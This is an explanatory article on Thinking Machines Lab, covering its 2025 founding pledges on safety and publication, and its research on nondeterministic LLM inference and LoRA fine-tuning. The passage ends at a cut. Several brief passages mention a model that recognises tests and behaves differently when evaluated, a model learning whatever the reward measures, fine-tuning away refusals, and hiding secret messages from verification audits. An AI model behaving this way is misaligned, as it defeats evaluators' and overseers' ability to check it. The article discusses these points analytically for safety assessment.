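# Thinking Machines Lab: open research, stated safety practices and what they show

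## Thinking Machines Lab and what it promised in February 2025

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, announced it on February 18, 2025. In a short founding statement released that day, the lab promised to publish its research frequently and to contribute to AI safety in three specific ways. It had about 30 employees and no product at the time. It has since published technical research on its blog, opened a service for adapting AI models, and released its first model in July 2026, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*.

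### Founders, legal form and money

Murati joined OpenAI in June 2018, after jobs at Tesla and the augmented reality startup Leap Motion. She started as vice president of applied AI and partnerships and became chief technology officer in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). She led the teams behind ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora. When OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, Murati ran the company for a few days. She had earlier raised concerns about him with the board, then signed the petition for his return, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. She resigned in September 2024.

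Her five cofounders had all worked at OpenAI too. John Schulman, the new lab's chief scientist, had cofounded OpenAI and helped design ChatGPT. He left OpenAI in August 2024 for the rival lab Anthropic to "focus on AI alignment", according to Reuters' *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati launches AI startup* (2025). Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. Schulman stayed at Anthropic only five months, according to Goldman's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (2025).

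Barret Zoph, the lab's first technology chief, had been a vice president of research at OpenAI, where he worked on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Lilian Weng had held the same rank and worked on safety, according to the investor-research publisher Contrary Research. Luke Metz had been a research scientist at OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch had spent eleven years building machine learning systems at Meta, then a year at OpenAI working on the training of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, according to The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*. Of the six, Weng had recently worked on safety and Schulman had recently cited it as a motive, while the other four were known mainly for products and training systems. Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had left by the end of January 2026, according to Contrary Research.

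Murati set the lab up as a public benefit corporation, eWeek reported, meaning a for-profit company whose founding certificate names a public benefit it must pursue alongside profit. Most American startups that seek venture capital incorporate in Delaware, and if the lab did so, its duties as a public benefit corporation are fairly light. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named public benefit. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted that benefit, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests, and directors owe no duty to the public.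 Users of the lab's models and outside safety researchers therefore get no legal means of enforcing anything in the founding statement.

In mid-2025 the lab raised $2 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Contrary Research puts the lab's valuation in that round at about $12 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia, already an investor, put in more money in March 2026, according to the lab's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). By September the lab was in talks to raise another $5 to $6 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

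### Models, weights and training

The founding promises concern models, and what a developer can promise about a model depends on how it is built and handed over.

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a "token", often part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. They come from training: the program predicts the next token in a piece of existing text, an error score measures how much probability it gave to the wrong answers, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form the rule for one weight is

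new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

and a training run applies it over and over, across trillions of tokens.

Inference means running the finished model to produce output, as a chatbot does each time it replies. The weights stay fixed, and the model adds each new token to the text before predicting the next one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or rewards. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build the model. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape a model's behavior, training it on examples of good answers, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that does not need example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring rule or a second model assigns each attempt a reward,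 and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. It works well where checking an answer is easier than writing one, as in mathematics and programming. A known hazard is that the model learns whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

A model has open weights when anyone may download them. A developer who keeps the weights private runs the model on its own machines and sells access, so it can see what users ask for and block accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer seeing or blocking their use. They can also fine-tune it further, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Open weights differ from full open source because a developer can release the weights but keep the training code and data private.

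In February 2025 the lab had not said which kind of release it intended. Axios noted in *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* that the lab wanted to be open in its work, but that this did not necessarily mean open-source models.

### The founding statement

Thinking Machines Lab opened its statement by describing three gaps in the field: scientists understand the most advanced AI systems less well than the pace of progress demands, knowledge of how to train those systems is concentrated in a few top labs, and people find the systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The company's purpose was to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable".

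The lab made its first promise, on publication, under the heading "Science is better when shared": "We plan to frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code." The wording dates from the launch, when SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025) quoted the same sentence. The lab said that sharing would benefit the public and "improve our own research culture". The second reason is self-interested, so frequent publication would make sense for the lab even if it cared little about the public benefit.

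Safety comes near the end, in one paragraph of a part headed "Learning by doing". The lab wrote there that it planned to contribute to AI safety by doing three things:

- keeping a high safety bar, which it spelled out as "preventing misuse of our released models while maximizing users’ freedom" (the misuse pledge);
- giving other developers its "best practices and recipes" for making AI systems safe (the best-practices pledge);
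- "accelerating external research on alignment by sharing code, datasets, and model specs" (the research-materials pledge). A model spec is a document in which a developer states how it intends its model to behave.

Press accounts differed on how central safety was to the company. Reuters called alignment a key focus of the startup, while eWeek listed three objectives that did not include safety: helping people adapt AI to their needs, laying foundations for more capable systems, and fostering open science. The layout of the lab's statement fits eWeek's list better than Reuters' description. The lab gave safety one paragraph, called infrastructure quality "a top priority", and said it was building models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields such as science and programming.

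All four pledges begin with "we plan to", which is weaker than an undertaking because a company can change its plans without having lied. The lab set no dates, did not define "frequently", and appointed no outside body to check its conduct. It also named no threshold for the high safety bar, such as a test result that would stop a release. The misuse pledge combines two aims that conflict, since every filter that stops an attacker also stops some chemistry student or security engineer with a good reason to ask. The lab did not say which aim takes priority.

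The lab ended the paragraph by saying it believed methods for present systems, "such as effective red-teaming and post-deployment monitoring", would yield insights that "extend to future, more capable systems". Red-teaming means having people attack a model before release, for instance by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions. Post-deployment monitoring means watching how people use a model after release to catch abuse and failures that the tests missed.

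There is a decent case for the lab's prediction, because red teams learn how safeguards fail and real users find uses and failures that no laboratory would think of. But both methods depend on conditions that may not always hold. Red-teaming is informative only if a model behaves roughly the same under test as in use, and a model capable enough to recognise a test might not. Monitoring works only if overseers can follow what the model is doing and step in before the damage is done. It also requires access to the model's traffic, which a developer gives up for every copy of the weights that someone downloads. The lab claimed only that insights would carry over, not that the methods would be sufficient, but it offered no evidence for this claim.

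The lab called this approach "empirical and iterative", meaning that it would release products, learn from them and improve. Labs founded mainly on a safety argument start instead from the premise that very powerful AI may be dangerous and that the company exists to deal with the danger. Safe Superintelligence put this aim in its name, and Anthropic wrote into its certificate of incorporation that it would "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI. Willison (2026) found the Anthropic wording in copies that a researcher had obtained from the State of Delaware.

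### What would count as keeping the pledges

The lab gave no criteria for judging whether it kept its promises, so outsiders have to supply their own. Fair tests must be strict enough that the lab could fail them, but should not demand more than it promised.

| Pledge | Kept | Kept in part | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Technical work appears in most quarters, includes posts, papers and code, and has enough detail for outsiders to check it | Work appears in bursts with long gaps, lacks one of the three forms, or is too thin to reproduce | A year passes with only product announcements |
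| Misuse | The lab tests each of its models for dangerous uses before release, publishes the results, acts on them, and enforces its rules on hosted use, without refusing ordinary requests wholesale | The lab does some of this, or its safeguards protect the hosted model and not the downloadable one | The lab releases a model without misuse testing, or learns of serious misuse and does nothing it could have done |
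| Best practices | The lab publishes at least one method for making models safe, in enough detail for another developer to apply it | The lab publishes safety results or principles without the method behind them | The lab has models of its own on the market and has shared no safety practice |
| Research materials | The lab releases code, datasets and a model spec that outside alignment researchers can use | The lab releases one or two of the three, or only general tools that alignment researchers happen to find useful | The lab has models of its own on the market and has released none of the three |

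The statement sets no deadlines, so delay alone cannot break a pledge. The lab could start keeping its publication pledge at once, because it can publish before it sells anything. The misuse pledge covers "our released models", and the lab had none until July 2026. Its fine-tuning service, open since October 2025, at first let customers train models made by other companies. The pledge's wording excludes misuse of those models, though its spirit hardly does. A model spec also needs a model to describe. The lab could share code and datasets for alignment research without a model of its own, so a long silence on those counts somewhat against it even before July 2026.

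The test for "preventing misuse" is whether outsiders can see a lab's effort to prevent it. No developer has prevented all misuse, and a test that everyone fails would not distinguish a careful lab from a careless one. Written rules are weak evidence by themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), which covers free access to models that the lab hosts, gives the company "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do. To show that it does monitor them, the lab would have to publish something further, such as the number of accounts it has closed or a description of an abuse it caught.

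The best-practices pledge is the easiest to interpret generously. Much of what an AI lab can publish is infrastructure research, which covers how to train and run models rather than whether they behave safely. A recipe for cheaper fine-tuning counts fully toward the publication pledge, but it counts toward the best-practices pledge only if it helps someone build a safer system. That has to be shown case by case, because a cheaper way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests is usually also a cheaper way to train it to comply.

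## September 2025: why language models give different answers to the same prompt

Thinking Machines Lab opened its research blog, *Connectionism*, on September 10, 2025, nearly seven months after its founding statement. Horace He wrote the first post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, with others at the lab. Large language models (LLMs) can give different answers to the same prompt, which is called nondeterminism, even when the user has turned off the randomness that normally varies their answers. The post explains where the remaining variation comes from and how to remove it, and the lab released code that does so.

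### Temperature zero and rounding

A language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities,

probability of token i = exp(score of i ÷ T) / (sum of exp(score of j ÷ T) over all tokens j)

and then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Engineers call this step sampling. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the draw departs from the favorite. As T falls toward zero, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, so at "temperature zero" the software simply picks that token every time. No chance remains in the procedure, and the same prompt ought to give the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't, either on commercial services or on a researcher's own machine.

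The differences start with rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent. Because results are rounded to fit, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and gets 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. In a more extreme demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab shuffled and added eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

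Most language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps fewer than three decimal digits, so the toy example is not far from real conditions. The errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records one such case. On one machine setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, with the same text so far, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. One different word can then change the rest of the answer.

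### The usual explanation and the lab's objection

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between two runs of the same program. Engineers commonly attributed the change to the graphics processing unit (GPU), which has many cores working at once. If the cores all add their numbers to one running total as they finish (an "atomic add"), the total depends on the order in which they finish. Thinking Machines Lab quoted a passage from Yuan and colleagues' preprint as an example of this view.

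Horace He tested the usual explanation by multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. The cores worked in parallel on floating-point numbers, as that explanation requires, yet every result was identical to the last bit. This is because a typical forward pass, which is one run of the model from input text to next-token scores, contains no atomic adds. Programmers can avoid them by giving each core a whole list when there are many lists to sum. When several cores must share one list of 100 numbers, they can sum five groups of 20 and then combine the subtotals in a fixed order. Some training code still uses atomic adds.

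Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, later checked this point at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. With the hardware, software and batch size fixed, ordinary inference programs gave bit-identical results on repeated runs for most models. Results varied for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, and Cankaya traced the variation to kernels (small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU) that did use atomic adds. The lab's claim therefore holds for the typical case but not for every model.

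### Batch size

A server usually gathers requests into a batch and processes them together, because a single request would leave most of the GPU idle. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at the time. Kernels divide their work among the cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order in which they add numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. Occasionally the difference in rounding between a busy server and a quiet one is enough to change a word in the answer.

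Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this with a single multiplication. It multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically the other rows have no bearing on the first. But the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products of up to a million each. The lab called the missing property batch invariance. A kernel f is batch-invariant if a request x gets the same result in any two batches B and B′:

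f(x, B) = f(x, B′)

This is a stronger condition than determinism. A server that receives the same set of requests twice will return the same answers twice, so it can fairly be called deterministic. But a user controls only one of those requests, so to that user the answers vary for no visible reason. No text leaks between users. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of neighboring requests could change a result, but their content never did. The problem can also occur on processors other than GPUs, since their kernels can adapt to the batch too.

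### Repairing three operations

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. The other operations handle each number separately, so in standard libraries batch size does not affect them. The lab generally solved the problem by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size, accepting that part of the chip would sometimes be idle.

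**Normalization** rescales the numbers that represent a token so that they stay in a steady range. The common version, RMSNorm, computes

output i = weight i × input i ÷ √(mean of the squared inputs)

and the mean requires a sum. In a large batch each core can take one token and do its whole sum alone, in the same order every time. In a small batch there are more cores than tokens, and a kernel written for speed will split each sum among several cores, which changes the order. The simplest repair is never to split. Small batches tend to finish quickly anyway, so the lost speed is tolerable.

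Matrix multiplication produces a grid of numbers, each a sum of products. Kernels cut the grid into tiles and give each tile to one core. When a small batch yields too few tiles, standard libraries split the sums or switch to another chip instruction, which may add in a different order. The lab compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size. Its version was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

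**Attention** lets a model draw on earlier text by computing, for each new token, a weighted sum over the tokens before it. Servers cache results for earlier tokens and may process a long prompt in pieces, so the order of addition can depend on how the text is divided. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, but only four if all 128 are processed together. The lab fixed this by writing new entries into the cache before the kernel runs, so that the layout is always the same.

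Avoiding splits altogether is too slow for long texts, because a single request with a very long history can leave most of the chip idle. Kernels normally divide the text evenly into as many pieces as will fill the chip, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, but the number of pieces can change with the load. The lab fixed the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

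The lab released its kernels as a library called batch-invariant-ops, with an example of running them in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. The first release left out the fixed-size splitting for attention, which needed changes to another software component.

### How much the answers varied, and what the repair cost

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text names Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers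 were identical.

The lab measured speed on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal. The lab said it had not put much effort into optimizing the kernels.

### Training on exactly what the model produced

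The same rounding differences can disrupt reinforcement learning, which usually involves two programs. A sampler runs the model to produce answers, and a trainer then computes how probable each answer was and updates the weights. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the same model that the trainer is updating. Both programs may hold the same weights, but vLLM (2025) explained that they typically run completely different kernels, because the sampler works on small batches and the trainer on large ones. They therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In effect, the trainer learns from the answers of a slightly different model, which makes the training unintentionally off-policy.

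Write q for the probability that the sampler gives an answer and p for the probability that the trainer gives it. In its documentation Thinking Machines Lab describes the standard correction, importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution by p ÷ q. An answer that the sampler produces too often then counts for less. Researchers measure the gap between the two programs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

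KL = sum over all answers of q × log(q ÷ p)

which is zero only when p and q are the same for every answer.

For the post, Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model of about 8 billion weights on mathematics problems three times. In the run without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through, and the divergence between the sampler and the trainer spiked at around step 318. In the run corrected with importance weighting, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes. In the third run, which the lab called "true on-policy RL", it made the sampler and trainer match to the last bit. The divergence was zero throughout, and training went smoothly without a correction.

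So a numerical mismatch can ruin a training run. The experiment does not show that exact agreement trains a better model than the correction, which takes less compute, because both runs stayed stable and the lab reported only one run of each method. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse in a different model, trained with a recipe that other researchers had already seen fail. The reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's score on a mathematics competition test fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When they repeated the training with exact agreement, the reward rose to 0.843.

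The lab did not apply its own remedy everywhere at once. In *RL Hyperparameters*, part of the documentation for its fine-tuning service, it told customers that the divergence "will not be exactly zero" and that, in its experience, training is stable when the divergence is below 0.01. By May 2026 it was using batch-invariant kernels for a model of its own, which reduced overall speed by less than 5%. It reported in *Interaction Models* that exact agreement had helped with training stability and debugging. Exact agreement helps with debugging because any difference between the two programs then points to a fault.

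### What others built

The developers of SGLang, another open-source inference program, built the lab's kernels into it and added attention kernels of their own. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, against 61.5% for the lab's version, though the two figures come from different workloads and are only roughly comparable. The developers also made random sampling repeatable, so a user who supplies the same seed (a number that sets the random draws) gets the same answer even above temperature zero. Two separate reinforcement learning runs then produced identical curves. The developers still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

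vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode too, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels as beta. It supports chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and a version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips offers the same mode.

Gond and colleagues, in *LLM-42* (2026), called the approach a poor fit for real serving systems, because one user who asks for a repeatable answer forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels. In their test, this reduced throughput by 56% for everyone. Their alternative generates text with the fast kernels, checks it against a computation in a fixed order, and redoes the parts that differ. Zhao and colleagues, in *CoRun* (2026), instead pad batches to a fixed shape so that the kernel's method stays the same.

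Their objection was mostly about overhead, which later work has greatly reduced. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek described batch-invariant kernels that it uses from initial training through deployment. For attention, it wrote one kernel that handles a text on a single core and another that spreads it over several, and designed both to add numbers in the same order. It described the overhead for generating text as negligible.

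Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of the open-source programs SGLang and vLLM were still slow in 2026. Depending on the load, SGLang's took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as normal operation, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. But they noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Much of the remaining variation comes from the inference program, which chooses kernels based on the batch. They fixed only the few values that determine that choice, tuned them for each type of traffic, and reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal.

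### Different hardware

Batch invariance makes results repeatable on one kind of machine with one version of the software. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on three generations of NVIDIA chips at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chips. Software chooses different kernels for different chips, and the circuits that multiply matrices also round differently from one generation to the next. The lab's kernels do not remove either cause.

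Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix multiplication kernels that avoid those circuits and always add in the same order. The results matched bit for bit on all three chips. In full runs, only one problem in one of the twelve combinations of model and test still differed, and they traced it to an attention kernel they had not replaced. Nobody has yet shown this match across chips from different manufacturers, where the software also differs.

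The number of GPUs can also affect a model's answers, because developers often split a large model across several GPUs, which then have to add up their partial results. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels alone do not make the sampler and trainer agree when they use different numbers of GPUs. When they also kept the order of addition across the GPUs the same, the divergence fell to zero. Image generators have the same batch problem, and according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), nobody has evaluated an equivalent fix for them.

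### What repeatable outputs do for safety

Horace He argued for reproducibility as a foundation of science and did not mention safety. The connection between reproducibility and safety has to come from evaluations, where researchers test what a model will do, and audits, where an outsider checks what a developer has done.

Differences in hardware and batch size can change a model's evaluation score by more than many of the improvements that developers announce. Yuan and colleagues, whose work also appeared at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition test, varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens.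 Both variations disappeared on this test when the same model ran in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding.

That figure is close to a worst case. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of about one point. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems on a server and varied only its load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Numerical noise therefore has little effect on an average over many questions. It matters more in a safety test with a few dozen prompts, or in one where a single dangerous answer counts as a failure.

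Exact repeatability helps most after something has gone wrong. If a model gives a harmful answer, investigators with the same setup can replay it, change one thing at a time and see what alters the answer. Developers can also compare a model before and after a safety fix, knowing that server load did not cause any difference in the answers.

But repeatability can also hide rare behavior. In the Feynman test, eight of 1,000 answers diverged from the rest at the 103rd token. If that divergence had led to something dangerous, 1,000 ordinary runs would have revealed it, while 1,000 runs with the batch-invariant kernels would have returned the same answer every time. Evaluators who want to know what a model might do need many random samples. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend running the test repeatedly with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 for a single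 run at temperature zero.

For audits the case is stronger, but it depends less on the lab's kernels. Cankaya considers a developer or a country that has agreed to limits on its AI work and might cheat. An inspector can rerun a sample of the recorded computations and compare the results. If small mismatches are normal, a cheat can hide secret messages or unreported work among them. If results must match to the last bit, any mismatch is evidence. When a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

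1 − (1 − f)^k

so checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of detection even if only one record in 1,000 is false. Cankaya showed that ordinary kernels are good enough for this, provided that they use no atomic adds and the developer records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size at each step. Batch-invariant kernels would spare the developer from recording the batch size. They would also prevent an inspector from detecting a false batch size in the outputs, and some inspectors might want to know it.

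Batch-invariant kernels make a model's answers repeatable without otherwise changing how it behaves. A model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent will give the same instructions every time. The post and its code count fully toward the publication pledge, regardless of what they show about the lab's commitment to safety, but they count toward the research-materials pledge only as a general tool.

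## September and October 2025: cheaper fine-tuning and distillation

Thinking Machines Lab published three more technical posts in the seven weeks after its post on nondeterminism, two of them about making fine-tuning cheaper. *LoRA Without Regret*, published on September 29, 2025, with chief scientist John Schulman as lead author, compares a cheap form of fine-tuning with full fine-tuning. Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation*, published on October 27, is about training a small model under the supervision of a stronger one. Other researchers had invented both methods. The lab measured how well they work, offered explanations and published instructions.

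The third post, Jeremy Bernstein's *Modular Manifolds* of September 26, is more theoretical. Training becomes harder to control when weights grow very large or very small. Bernstein proposed confining each weight matrix W to a manifold, a curved surface within the space of all possible matrices. On the surface he chose, WᵀW equals the identity matrix, so multiplying an input by W never changes the input's length. The training algorithm, manifold Muon, takes a step along the surface, limits how much that step can change the layer's output, and then moves the weights back onto the surface. Another rule divides the step sizes among the layers of a network. In the only experiment, on a small image classifier that trains in under a minute, manifold Muon reached higher accuracy than the standard algorithm, AdamW, but took longer per step. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* later tried the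 idea on GPT-2, an early language model. The best arrangement used Bernstein's surface for the attention layers and a different constraint for the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Training broke down when the two constraints were swapped.

### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. For each weight, the training program must store the slope of the error and some running averages, often at higher precision than the weight. As a result, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

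LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each matrix:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor, which the lab set to 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. At rank 1 they hold 8,192. The product of B and A has the same dimensions as W, so LoRA can still adjust every weight, but only in combinations of r patterns. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

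The trained pair of matrices, called an adapter, is small enough to send as an ordinary file. One server can keep many adapters for the same model in memory and serve customers with different adapters in the same batch.

LoRA also saves computation. For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to run the model forward, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out the change to the weights. LoRA skips the last of these and spends 6Nr on the adapter instead, so its share of the full cost is

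(2N² + 6Nr) ÷ 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

which comes to 67.4% in the example above.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Earlier studies disagreed about how much performance LoRA loses. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates, which scale the size of each weight update, for every setting. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, Tulu 3 for following instructions and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. It compared the models by their prediction error on the text, which is less noisy than grading sampled answers.

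High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The lab concluded that the data held more information than these adapters could store. Other researchers had estimated that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical training text carries about 1 bit per token. At those rates, an adapter would need about 50 million weights to memorize 100 million tokens. Useful learning needs less capacity than full memorization, but the lab did not say how much less.

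The 2021 paper that introduced LoRA recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many others followed that advice. The lab got much better results by adapting all layers, and the MLP layers accounted for nearly all of the benefit. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, so adapter size does not explain the difference.

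LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The best rate was about ten times as high, and a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models put the ratio at 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, the lab suggested a ratio of 15. The lab could not explain the tenfold ratio, since its own derivation gives the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for a model of width 4,096 with α = 32.

Large batches (many examples per training update) hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning. The lab saw this on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, and raising the rank did not help. However, both methods did best with small batches, so the weakness may matter little in practice.

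Outsiders have confirmed the main results. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when data was limited, again with a learning rate about ten times higher. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the post, explains how to reproduce the results with a widely used open-source training library.

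A user who ignores the advice on learning rates can lose most of the benefit. In one experiment in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), full fine-tuning scored 20.4% on a test of combining learned skills. LoRA scored 4.8% at the same learning rate. At four times that rate, it scored 17.4% and 17.8% in two runs, both within the normal variation between runs of full fine-tuning.

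In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning outscored LoRA at sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, but badly chosen learning rates could account for the whole gap. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, over 15 runs each at learning rates fixed in advance. Both rates turned out to be four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The best rates for the two methods again differed by a factor of ten. LoRA can match full fine-tuning, then, but on this task it was much more sensitive to a badly chosen rate.

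The tenfold rule may also depend on the set-up. With the lab's scaling factor of α ÷ r, the best learning rate hardly changes with rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that with a constant scaling factor and one common way of initializing the matrices, the best rate falls in proportion to 1 ÷ √r.

### Why rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning

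In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), and rewarded correct answers. It chose Llama because the Qwen models' original training included a lot of mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what they learned from the rewards. A larger run with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems gave the same result. With either method, the model learned to write longer reasoning, check its own work and backtrack.

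The lab had expected this because of how little information the rewards contain. When a model imitates a written answer of 1,000 tokens, each token is a separate correction. In the common form of reinforcement learning that the lab used, the model writes the whole answer first and then gets a single score:

update = (direction that makes this answer more likely) × (reward − average reward for this problem)

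The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote. All the information in the update about which answers are right comes from the second factor, which is one number. If that number can take K different values, it carries at most log₂ K bits, so a score that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit.

In the MATH experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it received at most about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B contains about 3 million parameters, almost ten times as many. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicted that LoRA could reproduce that result.

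The argument shows that a small adapter has enough room for the information in the rewards, but experiments are still needed to test whether a low-rank change can express the right behavior and whether training will find it. The argument also covers only information from the rewards, while most of the skill comes from the original model. If every attempt at a problem fails, the second factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

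*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) took the idea much further with TinyLoRA, whose updates often came close to full fine-tuning while taking up less than one kilobyte. This worked only for reinforcement learning on large models. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the number of patterns an adapter actually uses falls steadily during reinforcement learning but can grow during supervised training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove guarantees about a trained model's performance on new problems, which is possible because an update that small cannot have memorized many answers.

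### Distillation on the student's own text

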